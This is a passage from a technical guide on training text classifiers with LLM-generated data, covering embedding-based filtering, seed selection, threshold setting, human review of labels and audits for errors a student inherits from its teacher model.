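Some of this gain probably came from using fewer texts. The study did not train the classifier on a random selection of the same size as the filtered set, but it did train it on smaller unfiltered sets. With 100,000 unfiltered requests, F1 was 59% and the area under the curve was 0.67, both better than with a million. The classifier trained on the filtered set still did much better than this, by 18 points in F1 and 0.12 in area under the curve.

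The embedding model probably helped too. Ilin and colleagues took their embeddings from a classifier that already detected harmful requests, so closeness in those embeddings partly reflects whether a request is harmful. The filter may have worked partly by using a second model to check the labels. Filtering could work much less well with an embedding model that mainly captures topic.

The paper's description of the filter is also inconsistent. Its prose compares each generated request with the average embedding of real examples in the same class, but its formula uses the nearest real example:

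keep x if max_j cos(f(x), f(r_j)) ≥ 0.60

Here f gives the embedding of a text and r_j is a real example. The formula doesn't require r_j to have the same label as x. If the code follows the formula, an unsafe request mislabelled "safe" can pass the filter because it resembles a real unsafe one. Anyone who copies the method should compare x only with real examples that have the same label, as the paper's text describes.

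A small medical study does compare selecting generated texts by similarity with selecting them at random. In *Can Large Language Models Imitate Human Speech for Clinical Assessment?*, Ketir, Tamayo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to turn elderly people's written stories into spoken-style monologues, then used these to help a model predict each speaker's score on a dementia screening test. Choosing the monologues most similar to the person's real speech gave lower errors than choosing the same number at random. Compared with adding no monologues, similarity-based selection reduced the average error for low scorers from 2.38 points to 1.85 and left it at 1.24 for high scorers. The study had only 30 participants and its model predicted a number instead of a class, so it offers limited support for filtering classifier data.

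### Choosing varied seeds

Before generation, embeddings can also help select the real examples for the teacher's prompt. In *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation*, Lopez, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) embedded 5,000 chest radiology reports, compressed the embeddings to two dimensions and divided them into 50 clusters with k-means, which groups each point with the nearest of 50 repeatedly adjusted centres. They used one report from each cluster as a seed, so the seeds covered most kinds of report in the collection.

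Llama-3.1 8B then wrote new reports from prompts that each contained five of these seeds. The student, a BERT model with medical pretraining, learned to detect five conditions, such as pneumonia. For each condition, it trained on 50 real reports and 375 added ones. The table gives its average ROC-AUC as a percentage.

| Source of the added reports | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Real reports | 98 |
| Generated from varied seeds | 94 |
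| Generated without seeds | 90 |
| Generated from random seeds | 88 |

Varied seeds gave the best result of the three kinds of generated report, but better generated text may not be the only reason. The student also trained on the seeds themselves, which were 50 varied real reports in that condition and 50 random ones in the others. Training on the varied seeds alone would show how much they helped directly.

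Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Use Random Selection for Now*, found little benefit from using a strategy to choose seeds. They compared eight selection strategies with random seeds and with no seeds, using seven datasets, three teachers of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a RoBERTa student. When the test texts came from the same source as the training texts, random seeds produced the best student in 20 of 63 cases, more than any other option. Choosing seeds similar to one another was second, with 16 cases, and choosing dissimilar seeds was best in only 4.

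The most successful strategy on test texts from a different source was to have the teacher write some texts first and then use the most dissimilar of those as examples. It performed best in 14 cases, but the improvements were small and inconsistent.

The two studies may disagree because one had far more texts to choose from. Lopez and colleagues chose 50 reports from 5,000, while Cegin and colleagues chose five examples per class from only 20, which left much less variety to find. A bank with thousands of unlabelled messages could sensibly cluster them before deciding which ones people should label. If it has only 20 labelled queries per class, random selection is a reasonable default.

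### Errors and biases that pass

The filter works best on texts about the wrong subject. For example, GPT-3 wrote "i am a lover of painting" for a class about liking songs, and that text would probably be far from every real example. The filter can also catch a text that fits a clearly different class instead. It is much less reliable when two classes share a subject, as failed and successful top-ups do.

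Embedding similarity can be a poor measure of meaning when a sentence is negated. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared sentences with their paraphrases and their negations. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", one model gave a paraphrase a cosine similarity of 0.82 and the negated sentence 0.94. The embedding model that Schindler and Ruz used rated the paraphrase closer than the negation in only 71% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. When the choice was among three sentences that mixed negation with opposites, the same model got 31% right, slightly below chance. A similarity filter could therefore easily accept a complaint that an app "doesn't work" as praise for an app that works.

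Comparing a text with other classes as well as its own catches some of these mistakes. The score is then a margin:

m(x) = cos(x, own class) − highest cos(x, any other class)

The earlier PIN query had a cosine of 0.70 with "card arrival". If its cosine with a class for PIN problems is 0.80, its margin is −0.10, which suggests that the query has the wrong label. Castillo-López and colleagues, who used this kind of comparison, warn that one unusual seed can shift a class average far, especially when a class has only one or two seeds. The margin also can't separate classes that the embedding model places very close together.

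Any bias in the seeds becomes part of the standard for judging the generated texts. If all ten seeds for a bank's age-limit class are questions from parents, a teenager's own question will tend to score lower. If the teacher also writes mostly as a parent, the filter makes the imbalance worse. A builder should look for missing groups among the seeds before filtering with them.

High similarity scores don't show that the generated texts cover different dialects. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), an embedding model scored matched sentences in Standard American English and other American dialects as highly similar. This may help genuine dialect texts pass a filter, but a set written entirely in standard English could score just as well as one with a realistic mix.

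Similarity scores are also a poor measure of realism. In Lopez and colleagues' study, reports generated without seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to real reports, the same as reports generated from varied seeds and higher than the 0.73 for reports generated from random seeds. But a clinician correctly identified 96% of the reports generated without seeds as artificial, compared with 52% to 56% of the other two kinds, which is close to guessing.

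### Over-filtering

A strict filter can remove valid texts because they're unusual. Suppose a teacher writes 300 texts for a class, 60 of them valid but unusually worded, and the builder keeps the 100 closest to the seeds. If only 6 of those 100 are from the unusual group, its share falls from 20% to 6%. The remaining texts might have more accurate labels, but the student will learn less about how customers vary.

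*Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) warns that selecting for similarity to the original texts can push the data towards copies of them. Filters for language model training text have a similar problem. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) notes that removing outliers can also discard minority languages and highly technical writing.

Schindler and Ruz tried a filter that combined two tests. A text had to reach a minimum cosine similarity and also lie in a region about as crowded as those around its neighbours. In six of the nine entity-recognition comparisons, this filter accepted no texts. The crowding test was unreliable with so little data, because it needed 20 neighbours and a class with ten examples could supply only nine. The simple distance filter did better than this combination.

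Discarded texts can still be useful. A person can read some of the texts just below the threshold, and the teacher can rewrite any that seem to have drifted into another class. If most of the rejected texts turn out to be correct, the threshold is too high or the seeds are too narrow.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold that works with one embedding model can be useless with another. Cao found that most models gave cosine similarities between 0.2 and 0.8 to sentence pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar, but models in the E5 family gave them 0.6 to 1. Ilin and colleagues' threshold of 0.60 would therefore accept almost any text with an E5 model.

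Keeping a fixed share of each class avoids this problem. Given Schindler and Ruz's results, generating a surplus and keeping the top half of each class is a reasonable starting point. A single cut-off across all classes is riskier, because a broad class such as "general complaint" has lower similarities than a narrow one and could lose most of its texts.

The builder can quickly check a proposed threshold by removing one seed at a time, scoring it against the others in its class, and counting how many seeds fail. If three of ten real examples fail, the filter will probably reject a sizeable share of good generated texts too. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate, so it makes sense to pool the results across classes.

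Reading some of the texts gives better evidence. The builder can divide each class's texts into quarters by score, combine the matching quarters across classes, and check the labels of 25 texts from each combined quarter by hand. If 24, 23, 23 and 14 of the labels are right, from the highest-scoring quarter to the lowest, the bottom quarter is clearly worse, but there's little reason to discard the third. If all four quarters have similar error rates, the score doesn't separate wrong labels from right ones, and a stricter threshold won't help.

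Wu and colleagues used a more formal method, called conformal prediction, to set thresholds from a checked sample. In one test, GPT-4.1 nano wrote five continuations for each description of a patient's symptoms. For each of 100 descriptions, the researchers found the lowest threshold that would exclude every bad continuation. A single threshold for all new descriptions would then be the 91st smallest of those 100 values, since (100 + 1) × 0.9 rounds up to 91. If new descriptions resemble the checked ones, at least 90% of them should have no bad continuation above that threshold.

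The researchers also adjusted the threshold for each description, using the results for similar descriptions. Across tasks on diagnoses, research topics and emotions, DistilBERT students trained on the filtered data scored up to 3 points higher than those trained without generated texts. Unfiltered texts helped only on diagnoses. In a separate test with images, accuracy was 78.6% without generated images, 76.3% with a single threshold and 82.3% with adjusted thresholds.

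The scores in the text experiments were ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the same method can set a threshold for cosine similarity. Labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro determined which continuations counted as bad, so the 90% guarantee is relative to those labels. A guarantee about human judgement would require people to check the sample.

It is useful to set a maximum similarity as well as a minimum, because near-copies add little to the training data. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested several limits on how closely a new text could resemble earlier ones, using about 1,000 packaging ideas from GPT-5-mini. A limit of 0.80 removed 131 ideas, while 0.90 removed only a handful and still prevented late ideas from repeating early ones. At 0.95, some repetition returned. These numbers depend on the embedding model, so the builder should read a few pairs of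 texts above and below the limit.

The final comparison should use gold labels to test students trained on the filtered texts, on a random selection of the same size and on all the texts. A small test set may not show whether the filter helped. With 300 gold-labelled queries and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error on each score is about 4 points, far more than the half-point that the filter added in Schindler and Ruz's experiment. Comparing the students query by query reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a builder may still have to decide mainly by reading the texts that the filter kept and removed.

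## Human review: what to check and what it buys

A person who finds a mistake in the generated data can correct the label, delete the text or rewrite the prompt. Suppose the teacher wrote "My new card came but the PIN doesn't work" for the "card arrival" class. The reviewer can move the query to a class for PIN problems, delete it, or specify in the prompt that "card arrival" only covers cards that haven't come yet. Correcting or deleting fixes one text at a time, while a better prompt can fix hundreds if the teacher follows it.

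Few builders can read everything, so they also have to choose which texts to check. They can pick them at random, take some from each class, or concentrate on texts that models label differently.

### Correcting the labels of varied texts

*Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (Chung, Kamar and Amershi, 2023) tested correction and deletion on eight tasks, including emotions in tweets, clickbait headlines, sentiment in movie reviews and requests to a chatbot in 18 domains. The teacher was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and the student was BERT. For most tasks, the teacher wrote 5,600 texts, and each text's label was the class named in its prompt.

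The researchers made the texts more varied by raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to as much as 1.3 and by using logit suppression, which lowers the scores of tokens the teacher has already used often. After each batch of 20 texts, their program updated its token counts and lowered the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens by up to 7.5 points. At a temperature of 1, a cut of 7.5 points makes a token about 1,800 times less likely relative to tokens whose scores were unchanged, so the teacher may have to avoid words it needs to write texts in that class.

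Logit suppression and a high temperature both generally made the labels less accurate, and logit suppression did more damage. Each raised the students' accuracy when used alone, but using both was no better than using a high temperature alone. More variety did improve some labels. For example, when GPT-3 was at its most repetitive, many of the sentences it wrote as "background" for medical papers began "The purpose of this study was", which fits the "objective" class better.

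Correcting every label raised the students' average accuracy by 14.4 percentage points in the most varied condition, which combined a temperature of 1.3 with logit suppression. In the least varied condition, the gain was only about 6 points. (The paper doesn't report this figure, but it follows from the accuracy gap between the two conditions, which was 9.4 points before correction and 17.8 after.) Correct labels evidently help more when the texts are more varied.

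Models corrected these labels in place of human reviewers. For seven of the tasks, the model was an oracle trained on thousands of human-labelled examples from the same dataset, and for movie reviews it was GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt. As in the 2022 GPT-3 experiment, the oracles' corrections also carried information from human labels. Human reviewers get tired and oracles don't, so real reviewers would probably achieve less than 14.4 points.

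### Spreading 180 corrections

At 20 seconds per text, a reviewer would need about 31 hours to read all 5,600 texts, but only one hour to read a random sample of 180. If 15% of the labels are wrong, that sample would contain only about 27 errors. Correcting them would raise label accuracy across the full set from 85% to about 85.5%, which would hardly affect the student.

Chung and colleagues therefore used the checked texts to train proxy classifiers, which then relabelled the rest. Each class had its own proxy, a simple linear classifier that took BERT embeddings as input and learned to separate that class from all the others. The score for class i combined the proxy's confidence with the original request:

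S_i = 0.3 × R_i + 0.7 × C_i

R_i is 1 if the prompt asked for class i and 0 otherwise, and C_i is the proxy's confidence that the text belongs to class i. The text gets the label with the highest score. Suppose the teacher wrote a tweet for "joy", and the proxies give "joy" a confidence of 0.2 and "love" 0.9. The scores are 0.44 for "joy" and 0.63 for "love", so the label changes to "love". If the confidence for "love" were 0.6, its score would be 0.42 and the label would stay "joy". The label changes only if the confidence for another class is at least 0.43 higher than for the requested class, which gives correct labels some protection from a weak proxy.

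The proxies can fix many more labels than the 27 corrected directly. Among the 5,420 unread texts, about 813 have wrong labels. If the proxies fix 40% of those and wrongly change 3% of the correct labels, they fix 325 and introduce 138 new errors, a net gain of 187. If they fix the same 40% but wrongly change 8% of the correct labels, they introduce more errors than they fix.

With 180 checked labels, students in the most varied condition had a higher average accuracy than GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. Without correction, they had scored lower. However, GPT-3 had at most 18 labelled examples, so the students had at least ten times as many labels. The study also didn't include a student trained on the 180 checked texts alone.

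The proxies worked less well on tasks with many classes. With 18 classes, 180 texts provide only about ten examples of each, and the largest gains came only when the oracle checked everything. On movie reviews, where most labels were already right, the proxies sometimes made both the labels and the student worse.

### Why deleting texts did less

For the deletion experiment, one of the researchers read 360 generated texts per task and marked those that were out of scope. The share was 20.6% for emotions in tweets, 3.6% for movie reviews, 3.1% for subjective and objective sentences, and between 0% and 1.4% for the other five tasks. Many of the out-of-scope tweets gave advice on handling emotions instead of expressing one. One text generated as a movie review contained only the title of a Jurassic World film.

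For each of the four tasks with at least five out-of-scope texts, Chung and colleagues then trained a classifier on these judgements and used it to filter the full set. Removing the flagged texts did not consistently improve student accuracy.

The filters may have been too weak to test the idea properly. The one for movie reviews was 97.2% accurate, but a filter that removed nothing would have been right about 96.4% of the texts. Only the filter for tweets, with 94.9% accuracy against a baseline of 79.4%, had clearly learned to recognise many out-of-scope texts. The researchers also suspect that filtering removed useful examples near the boundaries between classes. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) similarly suggests that results with images may have been disappointing because some of the removed examples had correct labels or were informative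 in other ways.

Even when a reviewer makes no mistakes, deleting a wrongly labelled text does less than correcting it. Suppose ten similar queries are all about card arrival, but the teacher labelled seven of them "lost card" and only three "card arrival". Correcting three of the seven makes "card arrival" the majority label, by six to four. A reviewer who deletes wrong examples instead has to remove five before "card arrival" leads, by three to two, and the student then has only half as many texts to learn from.

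If the task includes a "none of these" label, relabelling an out-of-scope text is also better than deleting it, because it turns a bad example into a useful one.

The choice of test set can also hide the benefit of deletion. Chung and colleagues tested their students on texts from the original datasets, each of which belonged to one of the task's classes. But off-topic training texts can cause most of their errors on messages that the student should reject. On CLINC150, for example, GPT-3's texts roughly halved a student's out-of-scope recall. Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 daily messages are out of scope, and deleting off-topic training texts raises the number that the student rejects from 30 to 50. If the student's accuracy on the other 900 stays at 90%, a test on in-scope messages shows no change, but accuracy on all the messages rises from 84% to 86%.

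### An experiment with human reviewers

In *Is Lunch Free Yet?*, Bexte and Zesch (2025) had people relabel the generated texts. They studied content scoring, which means grading short answers by their content. Each answer to a school science question was labelled correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant or "non-domain", which means that it doesn't address the subject. DeepSeek-v2 (15.7 billion parameters) wrote 100 answers per label for each of 84 questions. Its prompt described the label but included no real answers.

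The best student trained on these answers had a macro-F1 of 30%, compared with 55% for the best student trained on real answers. DeepSeek-v2 scored 21% when it graded the real answers itself, the same as always choosing the most common label. Using more generated answers, up to 500 per question, didn't help.

To find out why, three reviewers labelled 250 generated answers for each of three questions. They first practised on real answers, and their majority labels matched the original labels well. They then labelled the generated answers in random order, without seeing the requested labels. They kept the majority label for each answer and discussed the 62 answers on which all three disagreed.

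Only 52% of the 750 answers that DeepSeek-v2 wrote matched the label it had been given. The share was 79% for irrelevant answers and 73% for non-domain ones, but 39% for contradictory, 38% for correct and 33% for partially correct answers. On a question about a plucked string, 14 of the 50 answers meant to be correct contradicted the right answer.

The table shows the student models' average macro-F1, as a percentage, when grading real answers to these three questions. SBERT, a sentence-embedding model, here gives each new answer the label of the most similar training answer.

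| Student | 40 real answers | 40 generated, requested labels | 40 generated, reviewers' labels | 250 generated, requested labels | 250 generated, reviewers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 42 | 18 | 25 | 5 | 38 |
| BERT | 39 | 21 | 25 | 6 | 37 |
| SBERT, not fine-tuned | 46 | 27 | 34 | 14 | 32 |
| SBERT, fine-tuned | 50 | 20 | 40 | 6 | 58 |

When trained with the reviewers' labels on all 250 answers, three of the four students came close to or beat their scores with real answers. Fine-tuned SBERT's jump from 6% to 58% is partly due to a change in the class mix, because the requested labels were evenly split across the classes and the reviewers' labels weren't. But when Bexte and Zesch balanced the classes in both versions, adding answers still helped with the reviewers' labels and not with the requested ones.

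The comparison with real answers is less fair. The researchers tested the student models trained on real answers by leaving out one answer at a time. On two of the questions, two of the five labels had only one real answer each, so leaving out that answer left no training example of its label. This limited macro-F1 to 60% on those questions. On the third question, which didn't have this problem, fine-tuned SBERT scored 91% with the relabelled answers and 82% with the real ones.

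In this experiment, reviewers had to label 250 generated answers per question to get results similar to those from 40 labelled real ones. Review therefore saved no labelling, but the builder did not have to collect answers from schoolchildren. A stronger teacher model would probably need fewer corrections, and examples in the prompt might also help.

### Which texts to read

A random sample is the best way to estimate the overall error rate but an inefficient way to find errors. Suppose models disagree on the labels of 560 texts in a set of 5,600, and 40% of those disputed texts are mislabelled, compared with 3% of the rest. Reading the disputed texts would uncover 224 errors, while reading 560 texts at random would uncover about 38. But about 151 errors would remain among the texts on which the models agree, and these are the most likely to be systematic.

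*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a project on international accounting standards, had three language models label 20,000 items. All three agreed on 11,161, which the researchers used for training without a human check. The other 8,839 went to human analysts, so reviewing only the disputed items can still be a lot of work. Lu and Smith's ensemble method finds disputed labels with only one model.

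Reading by class makes more sense when the errors are concentrated. If a set of 5,600 texts covers 77 intent classes equally, each has about 73 texts. A class as bad as GPT-3's "topping up by card", where two-thirds of the texts didn't fit, would contain about 49 errors. Reading all of it would uncover more errors than reading 180 random texts from a set with a 15% error rate.

The student's training loss can also point to labels that may be wrong. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared ways to use 12,000 crowdsourced labels. They bought one label for each of 10,000 texts, trained a model, and used the remaining 2,000 labels to get two more for each of the 1,000 texts with the largest loss. The gains over labelling 12,000 texts once were small: 0.1 points for offensive language and 0.4 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. An automatic method that estimates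 how often one label is mistaken for another did slightly better on both tasks. Labelling 4,000 texts three times each did worse than all of these.

That budget may work differently with generated data, because the teacher's first label costs almost nothing, which leaves the whole budget for human checking. However, the loss has the same weakness as SunGen's weights. If the teacher labels nearly every query about a new card "lost card", the loss will be largest on the few correct labels.

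Grouping similar texts can speed up review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2024), 15 students had 20 minutes per task to find correctly labelled texts. A program had made the texts by editing real movie reviews and tweets, for example by deleting words or swapping in synonyms. One version of the review tool grouped texts by type of edit, let students approve a whole group at once, and showed quality scores and a language model's predicted labels. With this version, the students identified an average of 277 correctly labelled reviews and 259 tweets, compared with 82 and 63 without these features.

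The reviewers found grouping by edit the most useful feature. A builder could group a language model's text by prompt, class or seed example, though the study didn't test this. Approving a group after reading a few of its texts is risky when the group is large or mixed.

### Rewriting the prompt

A reviewer's decision can affect far more texts if it becomes a rule in the teacher's instructions. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring, where each thing a tutor said had one of 30 labels. Six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled 6,595 of these utterances using an early set of written definitions. The researchers then measured disagreement about each one as the entropy of the models' votes, scaled to run from 0 (all agree) to 1 (all differ):

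D = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models and p_c is the share that chose label c. If six models split evenly between two labels, D is about 0.39.

Two education experts labelled 120 disputed utterances and explained each decision, without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol used their explanations to rewrite 24 of the definitions. On 4,032 other utterances, the accuracy of the six models' combined labels rose from 53.4% to 64.9%. If the same gain applied to the original 6,595 utterances, those 120 decisions would have produced about 760 more correct labels.

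Accuracy rose to as much as 60.5% when the experts answered questions about the disputed cases. When they instead edited definitions that GPT-5.6 Sol had already rewritten, accuracy was between 52.0% and 53.7%, about the same as with no revision. A model can detect that two definitions overlap, but it can't determine where the experts want the boundary unless they decide some cases.

Labelling and explaining the disputed cases took each expert just under three hours, and the resulting definitions worked better than ones the same experts had developed over six months (57.8%). The experts did the shorter exercise last, when they already knew the material well, so the result doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. The study also covered only one project and didn't include training a student on the improved labels.

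Rewriting a prompt without gold labels is much less reliable. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people repeatedly revised a prompt for labelling the sentiment of tweets, judging progress only from the model's output. Only nine had improved labelling accuracy after four or more rounds. A builder should therefore label a small sample before changing the prompt and use it to compare the old and new versions.

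### Reviewers make mistakes too

Showing reviewers the label they are checking can change their answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label quotes from community conversations by theme. Without suggestions, the majority view of five people included only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. Telling them the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect.

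Showing reviewers the model's labels makes those labels look better than they are. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, though its answers were identical. People working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of 200 quotes, while people who saw the suggestions found it in 19. The task was subjective, and experts might have been less easily swayed than crowd workers, but a reviewer who sees the label "lost card" beside a query could plausibly defer in the same way.

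Suggestions don't reliably save time either. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators took longer with them, partly because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a much smaller test in which two annotators took about 50% longer without a model's labels and agreed slightly less. Hiding the label seems worthwhile when the aim is to measure errors, even if it adds that much time.

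Reviewers who work independently also disagree, and generated text can be harder to label than the real text it replaces. Cohen's kappa between pairs of Bexte and Zesch's reviewers ranged from 0.45 to 0.91 for real answers but only from 0.31 to 0.59 for generated ones, perhaps because many of the generated answers were long and full of jargon.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling can introduce new errors, and this is true whether people or models do it. Kang and colleagues' reviewers were 85% to 90% accurate, judged against one researcher's labels, so letting one of them decide every label would make a set that was already 95% correct less accurate. It is safer to change a label only when two people independently choose the same alternative.

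### Mixing human-labelled and generated data

Reviewers can also label real texts and add them to the generated set. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the size of the training set fixed and gradually replaced human-written examples with ones from GPT-3.5-turbo. On most of their eight datasets, replacing up to 90% of the examples lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much more. Models trained on 5,000 examples performed reliably better when 125 of those examples were human-written than when none were.

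They also estimated how many generated examples it would take to match the benefit of 200 human ones. They fitted a curve to the scores of students trained only on generated data:

y = a₀ + a₁ log x

Here x is the number of generated examples and y is the score. If adding 200 human examples raises the score to y*, the equivalent number of generated examples is exp((y* − a₀)/a₁). On WANLI, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, the answer was about 17,700 extra generated examples, or 88 for each human one. Human examples were therefore the better buy there if each cost less than 88 generated ones. (The paper puts the ratio at 73 and states it the wrong way round.)

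The estimate was about 1,200 for a fact-checking dataset and 282,000 for questions about fairy tales, so the ratio from one task is a poor guide to the ratio for another. When the curve is nearly flat, small changes in y* change the result enormously, and Ashok and May advise against taking the numbers literally. Their tasks were fact verification and question answering, and their main student model was Llama3-8B, which is far larger than BERT.

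In *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation*, Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit from mixing human-coded and generated data. They trained BERT on 51 human-coded responses from trainee tutors, then on responses that GPT-4o had written. The best result came after 200 generated responses, which made up about 80% of the data. ROC-AUC rose from 0.744 to 0.774, a difference that was probably not statistically significant.

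The experiment doesn't establish 80% as a general rule. The number of human-coded responses never changed, so the effect of the ratio can't be separated from that of the amount of generated data. The researchers also used the same 256 test responses to pick the best result from several amounts and temperatures, which tends to exaggerate the gain. When they deleted the 4% of generated responses that GPT-4o graded differently from the requested label, the best score was 0.766, so deletion again did not help.

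With a budget of 300 human labels, a builder usually gains more from labelling real messages, if they are available, than from checking generated texts. Labelled real messages show how customers write as well as which class each message belongs to. Checking generated texts makes more sense when real ones are scarce or private, or when the teacher keeps confusing a few classes and a handful of human decisions could show how to fix the prompt.

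## Testing the finished classifier for inherited errors

If the teacher labelled the test set, the test will hide the mistakes the student learned from it, because repeating them counts as correct. A useful test needs real texts from the setting where the classifier will be used, labelled by people who haven't seen the teacher's answers.

### What a teacher-labelled test measures

*Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (2026) ranks versions of a student by how often they agree with the teacher. One version gave the teacher's label on 153 of 200 requests and another on 150, but the second could still be more accurate.

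A classifier can score much higher against its teacher's labels than against human labels. In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) used labels from Gemini to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, to find the phrase in a car advert that mentions a given feature. The student's F1 was 68.4% on adverts that Gemini had labelled and 55.2% on adverts that people had labelled. Inherited errors probably don't explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different adverts. The researchers also examined 60 of the student's disagreements with the human labels and traced about a third to mistakes in the human labels.

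Having people correct the labels on teacher-written test texts solves only part of the problem. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had language models write new versions of two reading tests. The new versions were often valid but easier for language models than the human-written originals. A teacher-written test would also leave out any dialect or kind of complaint that the teacher never writes.

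A builder with no gold labels can still compare teachers. In *RoSE*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on each teacher's texts and tested it on texts from the other teachers. Across six teachers and 11 languages, this method picked the best teacher more often than the other measures they tried. The method doesn't estimate accuracy, though, because the teachers may share mistakes.

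### An audit on 1,000 texts

Suppose a bank draws 1,000 real messages at random, has people label them, and runs both the teacher and the student on them. The teacher is wrong on 120 and the student on 130. On 84 of the messages, both give the same wrong label.

| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 834 | 36 |
| Student wrong | 46 | 84 |

The student's accuracy is (834 + 36) / 1,000, or 87.0%. Its agreement with the teacher is (834 + 84) / 1,000, or 91.8%, which is the score it would get on a teacher-labelled test. Such a test would catch only 46 of the student's 130 errors and would mark 36 correct answers as wrong.

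The difference between the scores depends on how many of the teacher's mistakes the student repeats and how many it corrects:

agreement = accuracy + mistakes repeated − mistakes corrected = 87.0% + 8.4% − 3.6% = 91.8%

A student that corrects more of its teacher's mistakes than it repeats would score below its true accuracy when tested against the teacher's labels. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this pattern when they used one language model's answers to mark others. Less accurate models scored too high, and more accurate ones scored too low.

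If the teacher and student made mistakes independently, they would both be wrong on about 1,000 × 0.12 × 0.13 = 16 messages, not 84. With many classes, they would give the same wrong label on even fewer.

Researchers measure such overlap in several ways. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) divides the number of texts that both models get wrong by the number that at least one gets wrong, which here gives 84/166, or 51%. It separately reports how often two models choose the same wrong label when both are wrong, here 100%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines these measures by counting matching wrong answers as a share of all cases where at least one model is wrong. The most useful figure for a builder is the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student repeated, here 84 of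 120, or 70%.

### Ruling out texts that are hard for any model

A large overlap in errors doesn't prove inheritance, because some texts mislead almost any model. Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match 33% of the time. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, matched on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

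The audit therefore needs a control, which is the same kind of student trained on gold labels. Suppose the student gives the teacher's wrong label on 84 of the teacher's 120 mistakes, and the control does so on 50. The excess of 34 is the best estimate of how many of the student's errors came from the teacher's data. If the student alone repeated 42 of the mistakes and the control alone repeated 8, the margin of error on that excess is about 12.

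The control should match the student in everything but the labels. When the teacher labelled real texts, the builder can arrange this with the 1,000 audit messages:

1. Split the messages into five equal parts.
2. Train one student on four parts with gold labels, and another on the same four parts with the teacher's labels.
3. Test both on the fifth part, then repeat until each part has served as the test.

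With only 800 training messages, both students will be weaker than the finished classifier, but comparing them with each other is fair. If the teacher also wrote the training texts, a control trained on real messages differs in its texts as well as its labels, so the excess reflects both differences.

Some texts are ambiguous even to people. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to separate errors caused by an ambiguous task from errors specific to the model. They used four education tasks with ordered labels, such as rating a sentence's grammar on a four-level scale. Two people who hadn't helped to set the gold labels took a short labelling test. If they made errors at rate h and the model at rate m, the share of texts with errors due to the task was:

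h × m / (h + m)

The researchers calculated this separately for errors one step from the gold label, which suggest a blurred boundary, and for larger errors, which suggest a misunderstood concept. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, but the estimated task error changed by less than a percentage point. They conclude that better models mainly remove model-specific errors.

Some of that stability comes from the formula itself. With a human error rate of 10%, cutting the model's error rate from 40% to 30% lowers the estimate only from 8% to 7.5%. The formula also uses only error rates, so if people and the model each erred on 20% of texts but never on the same ones, it would still attribute half of the model's errors to the task. The main results use a human test of only 20 texts per task.

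A builder can use the human test without the formula. Two new annotators label the 84 messages with shared errors, mixed with others so that they can't guess which ones are in dispute. If both independently choose the teacher's label for 20 of the 84, clarifying the class definition would probably help with those 20 more than improving the student would.

### Five checks, in order

Overall accuracy and overlap don't show which customers or classes the errors affect. These checks do:

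1. **Recall by class** shows which classes the student misses and where it puts their texts. If the teacher and student both send "card arrival" queries to "lost card" and the control doesn't, the teacher's data is the likely cause.
2. **Recall on out-of-scope texts** shows how many unsuitable messages the student rejects. The test set must keep messages that fit no class, which annotators may be tempted to throw away. With 100 of them, a fall from 50% to 27%, as in the GPT-3 experiment on CLINC150, would be easy to see.
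3. **False-positive rates by group or dialect** show whose harmless messages the student wrongly flags. The rate is the number of harmless messages flagged divided by all harmless messages from that group. Accuracy can hide a difference here if one group posts more hostile messages than another.
4. **Paired texts** that differ only in a group term show whether the term itself changes the answer. The builder can take real messages, swap "Muslim" for "Christian", and count how often the label changes.
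5. **Several training runs** show whether a result belongs to the training data or to one lucky or unlucky student. Results vary more with generated data, as Pecher and colleagues found.

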